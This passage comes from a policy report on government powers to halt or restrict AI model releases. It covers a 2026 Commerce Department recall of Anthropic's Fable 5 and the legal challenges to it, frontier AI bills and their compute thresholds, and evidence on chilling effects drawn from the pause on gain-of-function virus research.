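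Lawyers considered it novel to treat remote use of a model as an export. A person who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but not its weights. Commerce's export bureau had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown pointed out that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, a bill that would be largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

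For foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the deemed-export rule, which treats giving such a person controlled technology on American soil as exporting it to their home country. But the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model's answers reveal neither. The essay addresses Commerce's likely reply that a foreign laboratory can use those answers to copy a model's abilities by distillation. It points out that the rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is good, but a court might consider distillation a more practical threat than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do it.

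Two other features of the letter were new. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also reached far beyond the regulation it cited, which concerns the military intelligence services of listed countries. It applied equally to civilians elsewhere, such as a programmer in Toronto.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government's authority in an article written before the text became public. He suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, for example, equipment for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answers. But it fits the letter badly, because Commerce restricted the two models as a whole and did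 not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, had built its product with Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the directive. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that Legion had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company cannot make up lost ground in such a fast-moving market. Legion also invoked an exemption for "informational materials" that reflects free-speech principles.

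*Legion LegalTech v. United States* has no known ruling. Commerce withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, which left the judge with no order in force to strike down. No court has therefore accepted or rejected the government's legal theory, and officials could use it again.

### Objections to the procedure

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, objected mainly to the lack of rules for switching a model off. Krikorian had supported earlier attempts at government oversight and accepted that the models' hacking abilities were real. But the government had published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed and no technical finding about it. There was also no way to contest the order's scope and no independent review of the decision. Krikorian wanted all four before officials used such a power, and noted that they had instead told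 their own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order took effect.

The letter supports Krikorian's complaint about evidence, because Commerce gave its legal grounds in writing but not the facts meant to justify them. The complaint about appeal needs some qualification. Anthropic could apply for a licence and Legion did go to court, but in practice neither route offered a quick remedy. Legion filed on the eleventh day of an 18-day recall, and a judge could hardly have resolved a new question of export law in the week that remained.

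Krikorian's claim that the shutdown did not improve safety was less convincing. It rested on evidence that comparable abilities were spreading. In a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and an earlier preview of Mythos in three. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equally dangerous, and Krikorian admitted that export controls can gain time. Mozilla also had a stake in access, because its Firefox team had used the Mythos preview to find 271 bugs that it fixed in a single release.

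Security specialists made the practical case against the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the start-up Corridor, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which asked the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories pointed out that defenders must find flaws before they can fix them. As they understood it, the Amazon research had tested whether the model could recognise insecure code, an ability any model needs to write secure code. They argued that since attackers could get the same help from other models, the order mainly deprived defenders of a good tool.

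The signers did not agree on whether the government should regulate AI, but they wanted any regulation to use scientific evaluations developed with industry and academia, and rules adopted through a democratic process. They also asked for transparent enforcement that gives developers time to fix a problem, and for restrictions no wider than public safety requires. Many of them run or work for security companies that use AI models, so they had commercial as well as professional reasons to want Fable 5 back. In their letter, they defended access to a closed product and did not argue that Anthropic should publish its weights. They mentioned Chinese open-weight models mainly as evidence that rivals were close behind.

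Sacks defended the action against Anthropic, but in late June he warned that the country would be at risk if it departed from its "pro-innovation" strategy. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* linked the remark to the delay of GPT-5.6 and reported that investors also would have preferred clear rules to case-by-case decisions.

### Review becomes routine, July to December

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August and then declined to publish it. The executive order had classified only the tests and the threshold, but an official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" the rest just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it.

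Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk, though officials had not clearly defined either condition. A developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which the government holds it in a secure environment and the company's own employees may have only limited access. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, but even companies that work with them did not know whether they could submit one.

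The public may also have to wait longer than the 30 days. Under the executive order, those days come before a developer shares the model with its first trusted partners, and a further period of restricted access may follow, as it did with GPT-5.6.

Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". On 9 September, R Street and 27 other organisations signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules. The signatories accepted that some details might have to stay confidential but asked for the standards and procedures to be released. They warned that sharing these only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source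 laboratories at a disadvantage.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also described the system as de facto licensing. By early December, Congress had not replaced the system, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would give the task to a civilian agency, had not become law.

Leading American developers of closed models now normally go through government review before release. It is less clear whether they need approval. Formally, a company can decline to take part, and it may be free to release a model whatever the reviewers conclude. But Commerce has already sent one letter that took effect the same day, and no court has ruled such a letter unlawful. Few companies with a major launch ahead would want to risk another such letter, so they have good reason to wait until officials are satisfied. "De facto licensing"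 is a fair description of that pressure, although the public does not know how often, if ever, officials have used it to refuse a release since June.

### If the weights had been public

An order like this one could not have reached downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The developer also could not have ended the dispute as Anthropic did, by adding a new classifier and promising to keep repairing weaknesses, because anyone running their own copy could have left the classifier out.

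The law might also have favoured the government more against an open developer. The best argument against the letter is that remote use transfers no technology, but publishing weights does, and Rozenshtein considers weights the part of a model that most clearly fits export law. But the export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out. An open developer would therefore have had a weaker defence than Anthropic before publishing and probably a stronger one afterwards, which gives officials another reason to act early.

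The case gives some support to open developers' argument about marginal risk. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit that alarmed the government, and its maker, Moonshot, released a coding version under a permissive licence in the same week as the recall. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore did not take that ability away from attackers. However, this evidence covers only the technique in Amazon's report and does not show that any downloadable model matched what Mythos 5 could do without its safeguards.

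Eighteen days is too short a time to test the broader predictions about publication, concentration and safety research. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it went offline, so few studies can have depended on it, and researchers had little time to change what they published. No open developer is known to have received a similar order. But is-informed letters are private, so the public learned of this one only because Anthropic announced it. A smaller developer might have quietly dropped its release.

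## Do the rules reach universities and open developers?

Most of the frontier AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 don't affect universities in practice, because they apply only to developers who train models with enormous amounts of computation. They offer open-weight developers much less protection. A university is therefore unlikely to receive a halt order, but the companies whose open models it uses could. The proposed federal ban on superintelligence could reach universities too, because it defines forbidden systems by what they can do.

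| Law or bill | Developers covered | What officials can stop | Universities and research | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Nothing; the state can only fine | No exemption | No exemption |
| RAISE Act, New York (as passed, June 2025) | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models | Releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, through a court; later amendments removed this | Exempt for academic research | No exemption |
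| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Exempt if solely for scientific research | Partly exempt, but not models with "systemic risk" |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations; further duties for the biggest spenders | Development, release and internal use, by emergency order | No exemption in the definitions | No exemption in the definitions |
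| MONITOR Act (introduced December 2026) | Developers of advanced models | Any release without approval | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier developers | Release and internal use; the pace of development | None reported | None reported |

### New York, California and the campaign against the RAISE Act

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from a free-market think tank. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.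 The attorney general can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release.

The law has no exemption for universities, and its revenue test would not exclude the many research universities that take in more than $500 million a year. They fall outside the law only because none of them trains models at the scale it covers.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, which would have given the state an indirect power to halt releases, much like the one in SB 1047. But the bill excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent they were engaged in academic research.

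Universities were nevertheless among its opponents, at least nominally. The Verge reported in December 2025 that the AI Alliance, whose members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon as well as Meta and IBM, had been advertising against the bill on Meta's platforms. The Verge reported that the campaign cost roughly $17,000 to $25,000 and could have reached more than two million people. In the ads, the alliance warned that the Act would stifle job growth and slow a technology sector that supports 400,000 jobs in the state. None of the universities The Verge contacted commented, so it is unclear whether they had approved the campaign or knew about it.

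The claim about jobs is hard to reconcile with the bill. Its duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, which excluded almost every employer in New York's technology sector. The spending threshold and the research exemption each excluded the Alliance's academic members.

Opponents of SB 1047 had already made a better argument than the Alliance's, which was that a ban on unreasonably risky releases falls hardest on companies that publish model weights. Universities that depend on open models could then have lost future ones, even though the bill did not regulate universities. This argument concerns a few very large companies, including Meta, and would have made a less appealing advertisement than one about 400,000 jobs.

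Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended version drops the ban on risky releases and places the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington foreign-policy institute CSIS, describes signs of a wider consensus on this approach, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks. The objections to halt powers hardly apply to laws of this kind.

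### The European exemptions

The EU AI Act contains a halt power. If the European Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about a general-purpose model, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

The Act also has the most explicit protection for research. It exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, whoever does the work. A doctoral student can therefore train and study a model in the laboratory without becoming a regulated provider.

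The research exemption protects experiments more reliably than it protects the release of their results, although the open-science argument is mostly about releases. Once the student's group posts the weights for anyone to download, people may use the model for purposes other than research, and the Commission treats a public repository as one way of placing a model on the market. The group could reply that the Act's definition of making a model available requires a commercial activity, and that a free upload by a university may not be one.

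A second exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. Their providers do not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from others, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. An open developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks as a closed developer does, and the Commission's power to withdraw a model applies to both.

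### Three federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill has several tiers of duties. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a published safety framework and an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

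The halt power has no such financial threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model by any "frontier developer". The term covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A non-profit that published such a model would be as exposed to an order as OpenAI. Neither the summary nor the definitions in the July bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), exempt universities.

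To issue a final order, the secretary would have to find in writing that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the recall of Anthropic's models. But the developer would get much more procedural protection than Commerce offered Anthropic in June. It would learn the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. A federal court could then review the decision.

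According to the summary, these orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another export-control letter but might not prevent one, because officials could give a different reason, as Commerce did when it cited the danger of foreign military-intelligence users.

The July text defines "deploying" a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so posting weights counts. Releasing the weights of an existing model can also be a "substantial modification" if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that had sold access to a model for a year would have to publish a new report before or when it posted the weights. This seems reasonable, because publishing the weights removes controls that the earlier assessment may have relied on.

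The definition of catastrophic risk includes a limited test of marginal risk, excluding danger from information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, unless the source is another foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). An open developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's downloadable model. However, another clause counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available", and an open model's help arguably is. The two clauses may therefore conflict on the point open developers care about most, which is whether a risk still counts when an open model makes the same help public.

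Under the definitions, giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company could let a university laboratory evaluate an unreleased model without triggering the duties that come with a release.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares it with two competing bills. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An open developer could therefore face both federal and state rules.

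Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current practice, but it could go much further for open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported for the Daily Signal that officials told AI companies in August that the White House's voluntary framework exempted open-weight models, though they were considering whether to include them. Unless Schiff's bill has a similar exemption, a developer would need the government's permission to post the weights of an advanced model.

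The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what goes into developing a frontier model. These limits apply to companies, so a professor could publish a more efficient training method without breaking them, though a company might have to wait before using it.

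Most of these measures would start after 18 months, but the secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. During those 18 months, the government could stop developers before it had written the safety standards for judging their models. Jacobs describes the emergency authority as "targeted" and limited to serious and immediate danger, and Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

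Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for universities or open weights in any of the three bills. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a short news article could easily leave one out. But it suggests that neither universities nor open developers have been central to the drafting. The sponsors of SAFE AI still have time to add an exemption.

### Amodei's proposal

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei asked Congress for a power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Like the federal bills, his proposal would affect open and closed developers differently even if its wording made no distinction. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that took the proposal seriously would have to rely on blocking open models before release, and would have to be stricter about blocking them than closed ones. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models, but the power could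 have the same effect as a ban on the most capable ones.

Anthropic later circulated a less ambitious draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argues that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and that the company's business interests were behind it. This criticism complicates the suspicion that closed laboratories want strong halt powers to suppress open rivals. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was trying to limit the government's power over its own releases as well.

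### What 10^26 operations cost

A compute threshold is easier to judge in dollars. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is well below the advertised peak of a leading chip because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds on one chip, or about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million. The run would occupy 10,000 chips for more than nine months, and a university group with 100 chips would need 79 years.

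Academic budgets are far smaller. The US National Science Foundation typically gives each of its national AI research institutes about $20 million over five years, and these are among its largest AI grants. One training run at the threshold would use up the entire five-year funding of seven institutes. Ordinary academic projects are smaller still. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) showed that researchers could train a language model with a billion weights on four chips in 18 days. That is about 1,700 chip-hours, and a model at the threshold takes about 40,000 times as many.

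Shared computing facilities bring universities closest to the threshold. When Governor Hochul announced Empire AI, a computing centre for New York's universities, in 2024, she put its public and private funding at more than $400 million. In theory, that would pay for almost three training runs at the threshold. But the centre has to buy equipment and serve many researchers for years, so spending most of its budget on a single model would defeat its purpose.

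Training a model at the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations costs a tenth as much, about $14 million at the same prices. A well-funded academic consortium could conceivably raise that, so the EU's research exemption could matter in practice.

These prices will fall, while a threshold written into law stays the same. If the cost of computation halves every two and a half years, a run of 10^26 operations will cost about $35 million after five years and $9 million after ten. By then a national laboratory or a group of universities could afford one, and rules written for a handful of companies would apply to them too. Their model might be far behind the frontier and pose little danger.

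Legislators can prevent this by updating the threshold. Under the July FRONTIER text, a Commerce official would review the thresholds at least every two years, considering falling costs and more efficient methods. The official could raise them but not lower them, which should reassure universities. But better training methods will let developers build dangerous models with less computation, leaving some below the thresholds. To cover those models, a regulator would have to ask Congress for a lower threshold, which is the change most likely to bring academics within the law.

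### Fine-tuning a large open model

The cost calculation assumes that a group trains its model from scratch. Academics more often download one and fine-tune it, which may cost a few thousand dollars. If the original developer used more than 10^26 operations, the fine-tuned model's total training computation also exceeds the threshold, although the university paid for almost none of it.

California deals with this by looking at who used the computation. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount to train the model, so computation that another company has already used should not count against a university. Similarly, under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.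 For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a third would cost about $46 million at the prices above.

The July FRONTIER text is less clear. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. On the natural reading, the entity must have used that much computing power itself, so the university is not covered. But the bill's definition of a frontier model counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A cautious university lawyer could conclude that fine-tuning counts as training and that the total includes the original run. The university would then have to publish a transparency report when it posted its version, and the commerce secretary could order it to stop working on the model.

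Congress probably does not intend that result, since the bill also tells officials to set thresholds that exclude developers whose activities pose no catastrophic risk. Adding a phrase that limits the count to computation the developer itself has used would settle the matter. Without that phrase, a small group could struggle to tell whether the law applied to its work. Whether researchers give up lawful projects because of such doubts is a separate question.

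A university that only runs a downloaded model would be less affected. A FRONTIER order would bind the frontier developer that received it, and the July summary describes no power over others who already have copies. The university could continue its experiments but might not get the next version.

### A ban based on capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has a much wider potential scope. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no person or entity could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to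 do so.

The second half is far broader than the usual idea of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people across a broad range of tasks. Prosecutors could argue that the leading models of 2026 already do. The libertarian magazine Reason made that criticism in a November 2026 article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. The sponsors presumably have more powerful systems in mind, and courts tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But researchers would have to rely on that leniency while risking up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

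Open-weight models fit the definition especially well, because anyone can fine-tune them or connect them to new tools. A developer might publish a model slightly below the forbidden level that others can "easily" bring up to it. If running such a model on a university's own computers counts as deploying it, the university could break the law without training anything.

The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The sponsors' summary mentions no compute threshold, no minimum size for the organisations covered, and no exemption for research, universities or open weights. The full bill would govern a prosecution, and its definitions could be narrower, but the sponsors would have had an obvious reason to mention an exemption for science, since it could help win academics' support.

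Defining the ban by capability keeps it relevant as training methods improve. A threshold of 10^26 operations does not cover a dangerous system trained with less, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it judged models by their size. But nobody can check in advance whether a model will meet a capability-based definition. A laboratory can estimate a training run's computation before it starts, but it often discovers what a model can do only by testing it afterwards, when it may already have committed the offence of developing it.

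A general exemption for research would not solve this problem, because almost everything a company does before it releases a model is research. An exemption like the EU's, which depends partly on whether a model has reached the market, would let a company build the system that Sanders and Casar want to prevent, as long as the company did not sell it. New York's original proposal, which exempted accredited universities for academic research, would be safer, particularly if Congress combined it with a limit on computation. Academics could then work with models of ordinary size without fear of prison, and companies could not avoid the ban by calling their training runs research.

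## The claim that halts would chill publication and research

Opponents of halt powers expect much of the damage to come from a chilling effect on lawful work, even when no official issues an order. AI researchers have lived with such powers too briefly to show whether this is right. Virologists have more experience, because the US government suspended funding for some of their experiments from 2014 to 2017 and reviewed similar proposals for years afterwards.

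### How a rule can stop work that it does not forbid

The chilling effect starts with a power whose limits are unclear, either because legislators wrote it vaguely or because an official decides each case. A severe penalty then makes even a small risk matter. The proposed federal ban on superintelligence, for instance, carries prison terms of up to 20 years, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full sentence equals an average of about a week in prison. University lawyers may be even more cautious than researchers, because they will be blamed for approving a project that turns out to be illegal but are unlikely to hear complaints about research that was never done. The researcher, who usually has other ideas to pursue, picks a safer project or leaves the sensitive part out of the published version.

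A halt power would not necessarily chill research. If a compute threshold counts only what the university itself has used, a lawyer can check in minutes whether the university has crossed it, and a rule that binds only companies gives professors little to fear. The chilling effect should therefore be weak under a law like SB 53 and strong under a capability-based ban with no research exemption.

If government powers to halt AI work chill publication and research, papers on topics near the legal boundary should become scarcer relative to papers on safer topics. We should also see developers postpone or withdraw open releases that no order covers, laboratories move projects abroad, and researchers report in surveys that they have abandoned work because of the rule. All of these signs are ambiguous. Publication counts lag by a year or more and follow funding, developers also postpone releases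 for commercial reasons, and people who dislike a rule may exaggerate its effects in surveys.

Abandoned work is almost impossible to count. If a scientist drops a project before applying for funding, there is no application to refuse. When the fear is strong enough, officials see few borderline proposals and reject hardly any, so their statistics make the rule look harmless.

Comparing fields avoids part of this problem. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, describes what happened after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, investigated scientists' links with China. In the more affected fields, the US and China both published less relative to the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020. Scientists also told interviewers that they were reluctant to start or continue collaborations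 with Chinese partners. This looks like a chilling effect, although the figures presumably include scientists who were themselves investigated, and the pandemic disrupted laboratories in 2020.

### The pause on dangerous virus research

In 2011 two research groups, one American and one Dutch, altered a bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of safety lapses, including shipments of live anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox. The government responded on 17 October by pausing funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, a loose term for work that can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza,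 SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route.

The government withheld money but did not outlaw the experiments. HHS, the US health department, said that work under contract had stopped, but that the pause was voluntary for scientists with existing grants. The difference may have meant little to scientists who depended on the same agency for their next grant. KBIA (2014), a public radio station, reported that some of them said they had received "cease-and-desist" letters from the NIH.

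The pause directly affected few projects. NIH officials counted about 18 affected grants, contracts and planned studies in November 2014, the station WFDD reported. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters that the total was 21 and that 10 of these had eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The other 11 had gone without an exemption for up to three years. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* let the head of a funding agency make an exception only for research "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security.

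Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, told WFDD that it took ten seconds to realise that the pause would affect most of the laboratory's projects. Baric had been adapting the MERS virus to make mice ill, because the natural virus does not harm them and scientists need sick mice to test vaccines and drugs. Baric argued that the adaptation made the virus less able to infect human cells, and that mice do not sneeze. The NIH replied that a virus that becomes more harmful to one mammal might become more harmful to people, and Baric stopped. The pause's broad definition stopped this work directly rather than through a chilling effect, because nobody had to guess whether the rule covered the mice.

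Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who led one of the bird flu studies, changed course during the pause and studied the relevant mutations in a system without live virus. In *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota, he said his team would now propose the experiments it could not do during the pause. Paul Duprex of Boston University had seen colleagues' laboratory work left on hold and was pleased that they would "get some clarity".

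The pause's effect on nearby research is less clear. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on experiments that added to or removed a pathogen's abilities. Scientists use the same procedures for both, so rules aimed at experiments that add abilities would also affect those that remove them. But the count shows only how much work lies close to the boundary, and no known study has measured how many papers the pause prevented outside the projects on the NIH's list.

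Some critics think the pause stopped too little. Reason (2025) objected that the NIH went on funding gain-of-function experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that there is debate over whether that work counts as gain-of-function. If the critics are right, the pause stopped Baric's work on a mouse virus while riskier experiments continued.

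### A chill that outlasted the pause

The best evidence of a chilling effect comes from the years after the pause. In 2017 the health department replaced it with reviews by a committee that kept its membership and the details of its deliberations secret. By 2023 the committee had vetted only three projects. A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that this was partly because scientists who feared long reviews had begun shelving proposals that might trigger one.

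Reason magazine sees the small number of projects the committee reviewed as a sign that dangerous work escaped scrutiny, and adds that the committee allowed almost everything it saw. The virologists think the number is small because fear kept scientists from proposing projects. Both may be right, because the committee's total leaves out projects that wrongly avoided review as well as those that scientists never proposed.

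In 2018, Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University proposed infecting ferrets with a mutated bird flu virus. By February 2020 the review committee was satisfied, subject to a few clarifications. Sutton said the NIH declined to fund the ferret experiments that summer and mentioned the media controversy. In September 2021 the agency funded a version with a weakened virus and no live animals. Sutton welcomed oversight but told reporters, "I stopped dreaming up those kinds of experiments." Another scientist waited more than a year for a decision on a proposal that might count as gain-of-function research, without knowing who was reviewing it.

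The reporters heard similar accounts from nearly two dozen virologists, some of them anonymous. The virologists had an interest in lighter oversight. Republican politicians were also promoting the theory that the virus that causes Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory, so a scientist who avoided sensitive work may have feared a congressional inquiry as much as a slow review. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, has long doubted that such experiments are worth the danger, and he did not object to political criticism influencing what funders support. If he is right about the danger, discouraging some of this lawful work did good.

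Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much a related set of rules reduced research output: the security requirements that the United States imposed on work with anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous agents after the attacks of September 2001. They compared papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, as a control. *Pathogen Security*, a review of such rules, gives their results.

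| Subject of research | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

If anthrax and Ebola research had declined only as much as the control, anthrax research would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars instead of 3, and Ebola research about 9 instead of 6. The rules probably explain part of the gap, but funding also rose sharply in those years, and the analysis did not account for the type of research. The total number of papers on the regulated agents increased markedly, so anyone looking only at that total would have wrongly concluded that the rules did no harm. The same mistake would be easy to make in a field growing as fast as AI.

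Even a short interruption can have lasting effects on the people involved. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary delays in NIH grants. Among staff in laboratories with a single main grant, a gap of more than 30 days raised the probability of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40 per cent increase. Those laboratories were short of money, but an AI group that lost access to a model might not be. A halt that also froze grants would be closer to the situation they studied.

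### AI papers and open releases since 2023

No known study compares AI publications or open releases before and after SB 1047, SB 53 or the June 2026 order, and a simple comparison would show little. SB 1047 never took effect and was pending for less than eight months, too short a time for a decline to show up in papers. SB 53 requires developers to publish information they might otherwise have kept private. The recall of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

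Open releases continued through the recall. Krikorian pointed out that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the weights of GLM-5.2 days after Kimi K2.7-Code came out from Moonshot, also Chinese. But Chinese companies had little reason to fear a letter from the US Commerce Department. Nvidia, an American company, is a better test, and it released Nemotron 3 Ultra in the same month. That was only one release by a very large company, though, and smaller developers may have reacted differently. Nobody is known to have cancelled an open release because of either California bill or the June order. The nearest case is Meta's 2024 decision to keep an advanced model out of Europe, which Representative Lofgren attributed to European rules.

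In opposing the proposed superintelligence ban, Daniel Castro, president of the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, also argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. His statement includes no figures, and it concerns the benefits of models that the ban itself would prevent. A chilling effect would be an additional loss, caused by researchers holding back from work the ban did not cover.

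### What the June order meant for foreign researchers

The June letter restricted people by nationality, so it most threatened research groups with foreign members. Under its terms, a doctoral student on a visa could not have used Fable 5 in an American laboratory, but a permanent resident could have.

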